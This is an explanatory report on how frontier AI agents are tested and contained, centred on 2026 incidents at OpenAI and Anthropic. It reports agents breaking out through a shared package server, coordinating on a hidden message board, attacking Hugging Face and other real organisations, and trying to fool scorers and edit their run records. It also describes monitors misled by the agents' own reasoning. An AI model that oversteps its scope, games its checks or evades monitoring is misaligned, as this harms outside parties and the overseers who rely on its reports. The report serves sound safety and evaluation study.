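# Proportionate testing of frontier AI models: observing what agents do while containing the effects

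## What these tests measure and why their surroundings matter

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after returning an answer, an agent runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command until it finishes the job or reaches a limit on time or cost. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test these models as agents. Many of the tests involve dangerous tasks, especially breaking into computers, because the testers need to know what a criminal or a hostile state could do with the model.

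Such a test needs surroundings, such as machines to attack, files to read, software to install and sometimes an internet connection. These surroundings determine what testers can learn and who is harmed if the agent does something nobody planned. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted on the systems of real people and companies. Containment means the measures that keep a test's effects inside the test. Realism means how closely the test matches real use, including what the model can detect about its surroundings. Testers want a good deal of both, but the two often conflict.

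### From prompt to score

Inspect, the testing software that AISI released to the public in 2024, has the usual parts. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, the tester writes a sample containing the prompt, the correct answer and any files the task needs. The tester then gives the model tools, names a sandbox (an isolated computing environment where the software carries out the agent's actions) and attaches a scorer, which compares the result with the correct answer. The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it as an agent. A score always measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) points out, so the same model may do worse with clumsier tools.

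Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a badly configured web server. The usual format is a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The tester sets up two small simulated computers, one for the agent to work from and one as the target, and puts the flag, a random string of characters, in a file on the target. In the prompt, the tester gives the agent the server's address, asks for the contents of the file, and limits the scope, meaning the targets, actions and networks that the test permits, to that server.

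The loop starts when the model writes a command to list the services on the server. The harness passes the command into the sandbox and returns the output to the model as text. The model finds a login page, tries a few things that fail, reads an error message, changes its approach and opens the file on the 31st step. It submits the string, and the scorer finds a match and records a 1. The harness saves the transcript, a record of the run that includes the model's actions and, where kept, its written reasoning. Researchers can later use resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with the evidence changed, to see what it does. For a larger test, the tester would replace the single victim server with a cyber range, a simulated network built for security exercises.

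A 1 in the results file means that the agent found the flag, but only the transcript shows whether it did so legitimately. In a late 2025 piece for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman described a search of the agency's old transcripts for cheating. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, models had looked up flags and walkthroughs on the internet, and at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success achieved this way. On an internal test of software vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success in which the model had crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

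The task itself can also be broken. If the victim server never starts, the agent faces an impossible task, which is a test item that nobody can solve by the intended route. Such tasks are usually created by mistake. Anthropic recommends writing a known working solution for every task and treating a 0% success rate over many attempts as a probable sign of a faulty task. These checks are routine quality control for a quiz, but with an agent they also matter for safety, because an agent that cannot find the flag where it should be may look elsewhere.

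The model runs outside the sandbox. So does Inspect, which sends commands into it, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) explains. The sandbox therefore confines only the actions that the harness routes into it. It does not confine a web search that runs on another company's computers, so outbound access has to mean any route, direct or through another service, by which a test environment can reach outside systems.

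### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when it has a choice. These can easily differ. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has the knowledge to guide somebody through making a bioweapon but chooses not to.

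Abilities and tendencies also call for different measurements. A more able model solves harder items, but a model can have too much or too little of a tendency for a given task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places traits such as risk aversion on a scale from −3 to +3 and gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, so an agent can fall outside the range by being too timid or too reckless for the task.

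A single run often yields evidence about both capability and propensity. The invented capture-the-flag run is a capability evaluation, but its transcript also shows whether the agent stayed in scope after it failed to get past the login page, which is evidence about propensity. A tester who has thought only about capability may not have prepared containment for an agent that goes out of scope.

Models vary from run to run, so testers repeat each task to find rare behaviour. If an agent does something in 1% of runs, 100 independent runs have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of showing it at least once, compared with 1% for a single run. But if that behaviour is an attack on an outsider and nothing blocks it, those 100 runs also have about a 63% chance of causing at least one real attack.

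### Why testers remove safeguards and add realistic detail

To measure a frontier model's full ability, testers use reduced safeguards, meaning they run the model without the filters that developers usually include in the public version to block misuse. With the filters on, a failed test is ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to do the task, it may have refused, or a filter may have blocked it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists telling inability from refusal among the practices that make comparisons between models accurate. Filters also fail, and somebody may find a way round them after release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, lists reduced safeguards, along with better prompts, extra training and added software tools, as ways to approach the maximum ability that a well-motivated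 attacker could reach.

Realism matters for a similar reason, since a test result is useful only if it also holds outside the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to reflect real conditions of use as far as practical. AISI gave the agents in its cyber tests internet access partly because real attackers have it, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026.

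A test that is too bare can mislead in two ways. First, a capable model looks weak if it lacks a tool that any attacker would have. The International Network warns that poor elicitation, meaning a poor attempt to draw out what the model can do, leads evaluators to underestimate it. Second, the model may recognise that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. A propensity result obtained under this evaluation awareness may show only how the model acts when it knows it is being watched. Removing identifying details does not reliably prevent this. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (2026) notes that an empty environment can itself reveal the test. Either mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous model because of a reassuring score. That harm arrives later than a leak from a test and is harder to trace back, but it could easily be larger.

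Testers have good reasons for both practices, but both increase the risk if the boundary fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The split comes from work on products, but it fits tests well. Removing the filters makes a failure more likely because it takes away one of the safeguards against harmful steps. Working tools and a live connection increase the possible damage. In a product, the filters and the boundary back each other up, but a tester measuring full ability removes the filters on purpose and so relies much more on the boundary.

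### Three axes of isolation

AISI published a sandboxing protocol with its toolkit in 2025 to help testers decide how strong that boundary should be. The protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code. Host covers whether the agent could escape onto or compromise the machine that runs the sandbox. Network covers which external systems the sandbox can reach. The Inspect documentation and *Isolation Levels*, a guide from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describe real settings that illustrate each axis. These settings are not AISI's own grades.

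| Axis | A light setting | A strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A command line and Python, so the agent can run any code it writes | A few fixed tools, for instance one that only lists files |
| Host | An ordinary container, which shares the core of the machine's operating system | A virtual machine, which has an operating-system core of its own |
| Network | The open internet | No network at all |

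A tester can also allow partial network access, by letting the machines in an exercise communicate only with one another or by permitting a short list of named websites.

Grading the axes separately is useful because strength on one doesn't improve the others. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the tester's own computers but not other people's. The axes also overlap in places. Some model providers offer a web search tool that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply, and METR tells its users to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

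The settings in force can also differ from the ones a tester intends. When Inspect writes a container's configuration itself, it turns the network off. A custom configuration replaces the automatic one entirely, and Docker, the common container software, allows outbound internet access by default, so a test can be connected without anyone deciding to connect it. METR's strict level guards against some of this by blocking a run from starting if it cannot apply one of its controls. METR also advises doing a small trial run and checking what the sandbox is allowed to reach before anything sensitive begins. It notes that isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there, so a person should approve the agent's actions as they come in high-risk runs.

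### When a test is proportionate

In an engineering guide of June 2026, AISI described isolation as "matching containment to the risk of the work". That is sensible, but it does not specify when the match is good enough. Courts in many countries have a worked-out method for a similar problem. When a public authority restricts somebody's rights for a legitimate aim, they ask whether the measure serves that aim, whether a milder measure would serve it as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden.

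By the same method, an AI test is proportionate if the agent's access helps answer the question being tested, that question could not be answered under safer conditions, and the information gained justifies the remaining risk.

The second condition probably decides most cases in practice, since it can settle a case without any weighing. If a closed environment would answer the question, the open one fails. After its own incident, AISI moved towards this position, and it now treats internet access as something to be "actively justified rather than a default". The third condition is much harder to apply. Information and risk have no common unit, and the people exposed to the risk, such as a stranger whose server the agent might attack, have no say in the decision. The legal analogy is also weakest here, because a court is independent of the authority it reviews, whereas a tester usually judges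 its own test. A partial remedy is for the tester to write down its reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed, so that other people can challenge it.

The conditions apply to small and very common choices, such as whether to give an agent live internet access when it needs several software packages to fix a bug in a Python program.

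CAISI once allowed this access for this reason when it ran SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real past faults in open-source software. The access served the question, so the first condition held. But the faults were old and the corrected code was online, and some agents fetched it. Hamin and Edelman report that this succeeded in at least 0.1% of the logs. The share is small, but the wider access made the measurement slightly worse and the exposure larger, and a safer setup was available. The tester can install the packages beforehand and run the test with no network, which Inspect supports even on machines with no outside connection. If the question is whether the model can repair the fault, open access fails the second condition.

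To learn whether an agent can work out which packages it needs, the tester has to leave it some choice. METR's guide describes a middle course, a sandbox that can reach only the two websites that distribute Python packages. This still allows outbound access, though far less than the open internet, and it would not have stopped all the cheating CAISI found, because some agents got the corrected code by installing a newer version of the package. A private copy of the package collection, frozen before the corrected version was released, would close that gap and remove the sandbox's direct connection to the outside. The server that provides the packages would then be part of the boundary, so somebody would have to check what it can reach.

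## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a closed test with one shared service

The largest of the 2026 incidents happened while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they got out through a package server of this kind, which supplied their software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

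### The test and its package service

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The tasks come from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel (*ExploitGym*, 2026). In each one, an agent receives a program and a specified flaw, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack that retrieves a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents were instructed to use only that flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

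OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python and a way to install software, and blocked direct connections to the internet. It also used reduced safeguards, which it disclosed in its first public statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

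Agents that work on software need packages, and these containers could not download any themselves. OpenAI therefore ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a package manager made by the company JFrog. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory fetched it from a public collection, stored a copy and passed it on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 2026 that it used this arrangement because it reduced the containers' contact with the outside and made installation more reliable.

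Artifactory needed an internet connection to fetch packages, so an agent could gain outbound access by exploiting a flaw in the software to make it fetch something else. Agents in different runs could communicate without exploiting a flaw, because the runs shared one copy of Artifactory, many of them with the same login, and an agent could find whatever another had stored there. METR notes that Artifactory does not isolate its users from one another, so agents could see other runs installing packages before any agent had sent a message.

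The container's boundary was only as strong as Artifactory, even though a container with no direct connection looks strict on AISI's network axis. OpenAI had placed Artifactory within reach of agents whose whole assignment was to exploit software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but such a test cannot easily cover undiscovered flaws. JFrog's release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out.

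### Warnings from May to July

The first signs appeared during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. OpenAI ran this training in the same container system. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it relied on Google Drive files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, stuck because a database file was missing, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory.

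In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access, but the significance of this did not reach the people who later led the response to the July outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says "could" instead of "should".

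The clearest warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it that day to an ExploitGym run and found the shared service failing in two ways: the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

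That decision looks very bad in hindsight, but it is understandable, because a hacking test that is working properly produces alarming traffic. A responder can learn little from an alert about scanning unless the tester has written down which machines are in scope and what should end the run.

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline and found that agents had administrator-level control. OpenAI then blocked the flaw they had used, removed the shared login from new runs and started a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the messages. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

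This repair fixed a software fault. It left in place one internet-connected service that all the runs could reach, and it did not change the models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and dates the start of the persistent research model's training to 11 June. Earlier agents' messages were still in Artifactory then. Wiping this message board could not remove whatever the model had already learned from using it.

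### The intrusion and its scale

Within a day of the restart, agents got back on the internet through flaws that OpenAI had not known about. By the evening of 8 July they had a new message board. On 9 July they took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and made it their base for later attacks. The next day one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

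The break-in began on the morning of 11 July, when the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal credentials. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, the break-in affected 41 workers (the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets), and the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

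METR estimated that about 1,200 agents communicated on the main board, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The runs were not independent, whatever OpenAI had intended. Once one agent found a working login, hundreds of others had it too, including agents that might never have found one alone. The usual way of estimating risk from repeated runs assumes independence, so a tester who measured single agents and multiplied by the number of runs would have badly underestimated the danger.

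Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had cut the agents off by 13 July. A large share of the runs had already ended simultaneously early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. At the time, it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

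OpenAI also did not know at first that it was the source of the breach at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate a different attack, in which agents were taking over parts of its own research infrastructure. It found some Hugging Face logins among the agents' files, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI thus learned that it was the source, partly from Hugging Face's reply.

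### Impossible tasks and long runs

Most of the trouble started with agents that could not do what the test asked. OpenAI later checked its records and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had solved before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

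According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above 198. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had been getting credit for some impossible tasks, presumably by obtaining the flag in another way. This could easily happen because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct. Apart from any question of safety, the capability score would then be somewhat too high.

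Nobody wrote these tasks to be impossible. It is often hard to tell whether a real flaw permits an attack, and finding out is part of the purpose of the test. This makes it difficult to follow Anthropic's advice to prepare a working solution for every task. But its other warning sign, a 0% success rate over many attempts, appeared in OpenAI's own results. OpenAI could have set the 198 tasks aside, or given them short budgets until somebody had looked at them. That would have risked missing the first model to solve one, which a tester would want to know about, but tasks that every model fails don't help testers distinguish between current models.

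Long runs made the problem worse. To find the models' upper limit, OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and many ran for several days. The more reasoning an agent used, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. This makes sense because a stuck agent with little budget left soon fails the task, while one with days left and a habit of persisting goes on to try things it would not have tried first. Agents with large budgets also organised the others, and one handed out hundreds of assignments.

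Training had also encouraged the model to probe the systems around it. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that such attempts became more common over one of the runs that produced the research model. Some of these attempts worked, and the training software rewarded them. In one case, the task required a social media post with a particular time on it, but the tool had no way to set the time. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received the reward.

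### What the agents were after

In its first statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR's investigators, working from about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and took it to mean that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw.

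METR sampled 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model sorted the agents, and the investigators had little time to check its work, so the exact figures may be somewhat off. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs to get past the check they expected.

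There was no such check. Any of these agents could have submitted the computed flag to OpenAI's scorer and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. A false belief about the grading drove much of their behaviour. This is awkward for test designers, who think a good deal about whether the target looks real to the model, but perhaps less about what the model will assume about its grader.

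The agents' written reasoning leaves little doubt that they recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Many noted the problem and carried on, including one that wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

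A few agents did refuse. One saw the others taking over Hugging Face's servers and wrote that this was "clearly unethical. We won't." Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected. But a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. A tester could easily fix the second problem by giving every agent a way to report a broken task or a breach and then stop.

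### Which behaviour the test measured

ExploitGym is a capability evaluation, and the ExploitGym paper cautions that a higher score does not mean a better or safer model. OpenAI chose the test conditions to measure capability, and they differed a great deal from the conditions in its products.

| Condition | The July test | OpenAI's products |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Off | On |
| Instructions | Short and generic | In Codex, its coding product, encouragement to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions |
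| Review of risky actions | None | In Codex, an optional second model that can block an action or ask the user |
| Reasoning budget | In some runs, far beyond any product | Smaller |

After the incident, OpenAI built a propensity evaluation from the same tasks to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its scope. Its preliminary finding was that the production harness and instructions could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its level under the lighter set-up used for research models. OpenAI's technical report attributes this result to the Codex harness in one passage and gives a similar figure, a drop of over 100 times, for the ChatGPT harness in another. By late July OpenAI had also locked away the research model that did most of the attacking, so the comparison may not cover that model.

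If the finding holds, the July runs showed what these models do with light instructions, an unsolvable task and a great deal of time, and they are a poor guide to what an ordinary Codex user would see. That would count in OpenAI's favour. It would also mean that the tendency to go out of scope depends on both the model and its set-up, much as a capability score does.

But the effect outside the test depends on how many attacks remain, which a fall to 1% of a baseline does not show. If 5% of runs had gone out of scope under the research set-up, the production set-up would reduce that to 0.05% at most, which is still up to 10 runs in 20,000. One would be enough if the other runs could learn from it. The research set-up was also a real setting, in which OpenAI was running capable agents on machines with a route to the internet. The July runs were therefore a very realistic, though unplanned,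 test of how the models behave inside OpenAI's own research environment.

OpenAI had to remove the blocking filters because they can lower the score. It could still have used a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person, since this does not lower the score. OpenAI already had such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

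The July test therefore fails the second of the conditions for a proportionate test set out earlier. OpenAI could have investigated the same capability with monitoring switched on and a separate, frozen package store for each run. It has since removed Artifactory from this environment as part of a wider rebuild.

### A rare confluence or a deeper fault

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It cites impossible tasks, models that persist over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assigned goal. The harness comparison fits this explanation, since the same kind of task produced far less trouble under other conditions. The refusals also fit, and they suggest that some of the models' training against harmful behaviour still had an effect.

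Critics see a problem of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend. They object that the circumstances OpenAI lists are neither rare nor independent. Any large collection of tasks will contain impossible ones, and OpenAI itself says that it is difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. OpenAI trained for persistence because it is useful. The message board followed from both circumstances, because persistent agents with impossible tasks built it, and they built another after OpenAI wiped the first. On this view, the underlying fault is that training produced models that looked for ways to cheat and knew they were cheating. Blocking individual tricks does not correct that fault, and penalising the tricks that monitors catch might teach a model to hide the rest.

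The evidence supports the critics' objection to the word "rare". The May notes came from training tasks about a spreadsheet and a protein database, not from hacking tests. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model took part in the July attack. On 19 July, agents running on another model, with different training, found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. The review of training records also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the runs used to train the research model.

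Some critics go much further and see the incident as a large step towards agents that could keep a hidden presence inside an AI company and eventually take control of it. The evidence for this view is weaker. Most of the agents' attempts at deception targeted an automated scorer and security checks in their way, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. This is somewhat reassuring, but METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts.

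The two sides are closer than they sound. OpenAI also lists cheating for reward and unauthorised communication among the patterns of misalignment behind the incident, and it is changing its training to address them. They disagree about whether correcting such patterns one at a time will be enough. Experiments could narrow the disagreement by repeating the test with one change at a time: only solvable tasks, short budgets or no channel between runs. If agents stopped probing their surroundings once every task had a solution, OpenAI's account would look much stronger. The harness comparison cannot settle the disagreement because it changed the tools and instructions together and kept the impossible tasks.

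## Anthropic and Irregular: a test wrongly believed to be offline

The machines on which Anthropic tested its Claude models had a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew about. Unlike the agents OpenAI tested in the same year, the models therefore did not have to defeat any software to reach the internet. In seven runs, they used the connection to gain unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest run dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found none of them until 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its old transcripts.

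### A false statement and a missing limit

The contractor was Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models. All seven runs were capture-the-flag tasks in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was working in a simulation with no internet access, according to Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular but does not explain what each side had understood. Irregular has said little in public beyond a comment, reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), that its own investigation was continuing. Axios later corrected the article to clarify that the models had not "escaped".

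Anthropic's prompt described the network, but the network was part of Irregular's environment, and nobody checked that the two matched. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The small trial run that METR advises is a way to start that takes little effort. If a request from inside the sandbox reaches an outside address, the prompt is wrong.

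None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or restricted where the model could look for the flag, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). This omission does little harm in a sealed environment, where the agent can reach only the exercise. But in this test the network was open, and nothing marked where the exercise ended.

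The models ran with reduced safeguards but kept their ordinary safety training. In each run a single copy of the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours with nobody watching. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in August 2026 that this lack of monitoring was the failure common to all that summer's incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." The Anthropic transcripts support this view. One model took more than 1,300 actions between reaching the internet and doing its worst damage, so a person reading along would have had plenty of time to step in.

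Anthropic has pointed out that the misuse filters on its public models would have blocked the attacks. The filters would also have blocked the test itself. When Anthropic later ran them over the transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise.

### How each model reached a real target

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a chat application that belonged to an invented company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the user's name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of the business's users, read their records and deleted an account, and it lost access only when the site stopped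 responding. In four runs, Opus 4.7 made the same mistake with the same business. Each time it recognised at some point that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in the exercise that told the invented company's staff to install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for its target to install it. It spent most of the run trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it in that time. The model used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to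 inspect them, but anyone could have installed it.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet, used about 50,000 tokens considering whether it was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. The model then scanned thousands of addresses, mistook some nearby machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one organisation's systems. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped attacking it.

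In the January run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognized that it could no longer solve the task and tried to end it with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. It also explored, got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget.

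Like many of the agents in OpenAI's test, the internal model and Opus 4.6 faced impossible tasks, but theirs had become impossible partway through. Preparing a working solution in advance, as Anthropic recommends, would not have revealed this. The harness would have had to keep checking that the target was still there.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models that they had no internet access, they appeared to believe it, and capture-the-flag tasks involve attacking machines. Anthropic noted that, of the three models it then knew were involved, only the newest stopped when it realised that its target was real. This was consistent with newer models behaving better, but Anthropic said it would need more tests to be sure.

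The diagnosis changed in two steps. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still described a failure of operational security but added two problems in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. The September report calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what it is doing. Recklessness means that it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

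The July account had relied on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Several experiments had given Anthropic reason to doubt the models' own accounts.

In one, the researchers showed each result from the Mythos 5 run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. Mythos 5 had clearly said so about only 1% during the run. For the internal model, the figures were 66% and 31% in the stretch where it debated the question.

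Part of this gap is reasonable. The fresh copies had not received Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet, and security exercises often contain realistic imitations, so a model given that assurance should not reject it after one realistic result. But the evidence accumulates with each such result. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to being in a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in an imitation. If the signs are independent, seven of them make the real internet more likely than not (the odds become 2⁷ to 99, or 128 to 99). Signs from a good imitation would not be fully independent, so it might take many more. Mythos 5 still had well over a thousand actions in which to reconsider, and it never tested the question systematically. It even treated the 2026 date on the machines as proof that somebody had staged them.

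The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That share fell to around 15% by about action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown in the meantime.

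The answers also varied with the question. When the researchers told Mythos 5 that no operator would read its reply, it acknowledged harm in 27% of cases instead of 13%. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was carrying on, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. Opus 4.7 said that it had authorisation in 75% of its answers, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Because the models' stated beliefs changed so easily, they are weak evidence of what guided the models' actions.

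Anthropic no longer infers what a model believes directly from what it says. It still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also looked for hidden doubts in the models' internal activity, but considers the results inconclusive on their own.

Anthropic ran a monitor, itself a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript. When the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was wrong. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the internal model's case, since the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm. Testers would therefore benefit from running two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and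 one that sees only the actions.

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training and found no single cause, but it did find a decision it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its staff found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. Much of the training also takes place in simulations, where a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right. Anthropic suspects that this may make its models more likely to conclude the same whenever they are unsure.

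The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traces the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since all the incidents came from one contractor's environments. This seems to explain how outsiders were harmed, because the same models would have harmed nobody if the network had been closed. But it doesn't explain why a model attacks a target just after writing that the target is a real company.

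### Replaying the decisions

To find out what had driven the models' choices, Anthropic used resampling, which works as follows.

1. The researchers choose a moment in the transcript shortly before a harmful action and remove everything after it.
2. They change something in what remains, for instance by adding a line to the output of the model's last command.
3. They run the same model many times from that point. If a replay covers several steps, another Claude model makes up the outputs of further commands, so that nothing reaches the real target.
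4. A grading model reads each continuation and records whether the model acted against the target.
5. The researchers compare the result with replays of the unedited transcript.

The comparison is more reliable than either rate alone, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort both. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic obtained these rates of action against the real business:

| What the researchers added | Reading only | Changing data, scanning or trying to get past a login | Total |
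|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A notice on the business's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition, which would make the totals 33, 32, 11 and 0. The drop from 33 to 11 is much too large to be chance. The totals of 33 and 32 differ by one replay, but a real drop of ten percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample of this size. Zero out of 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

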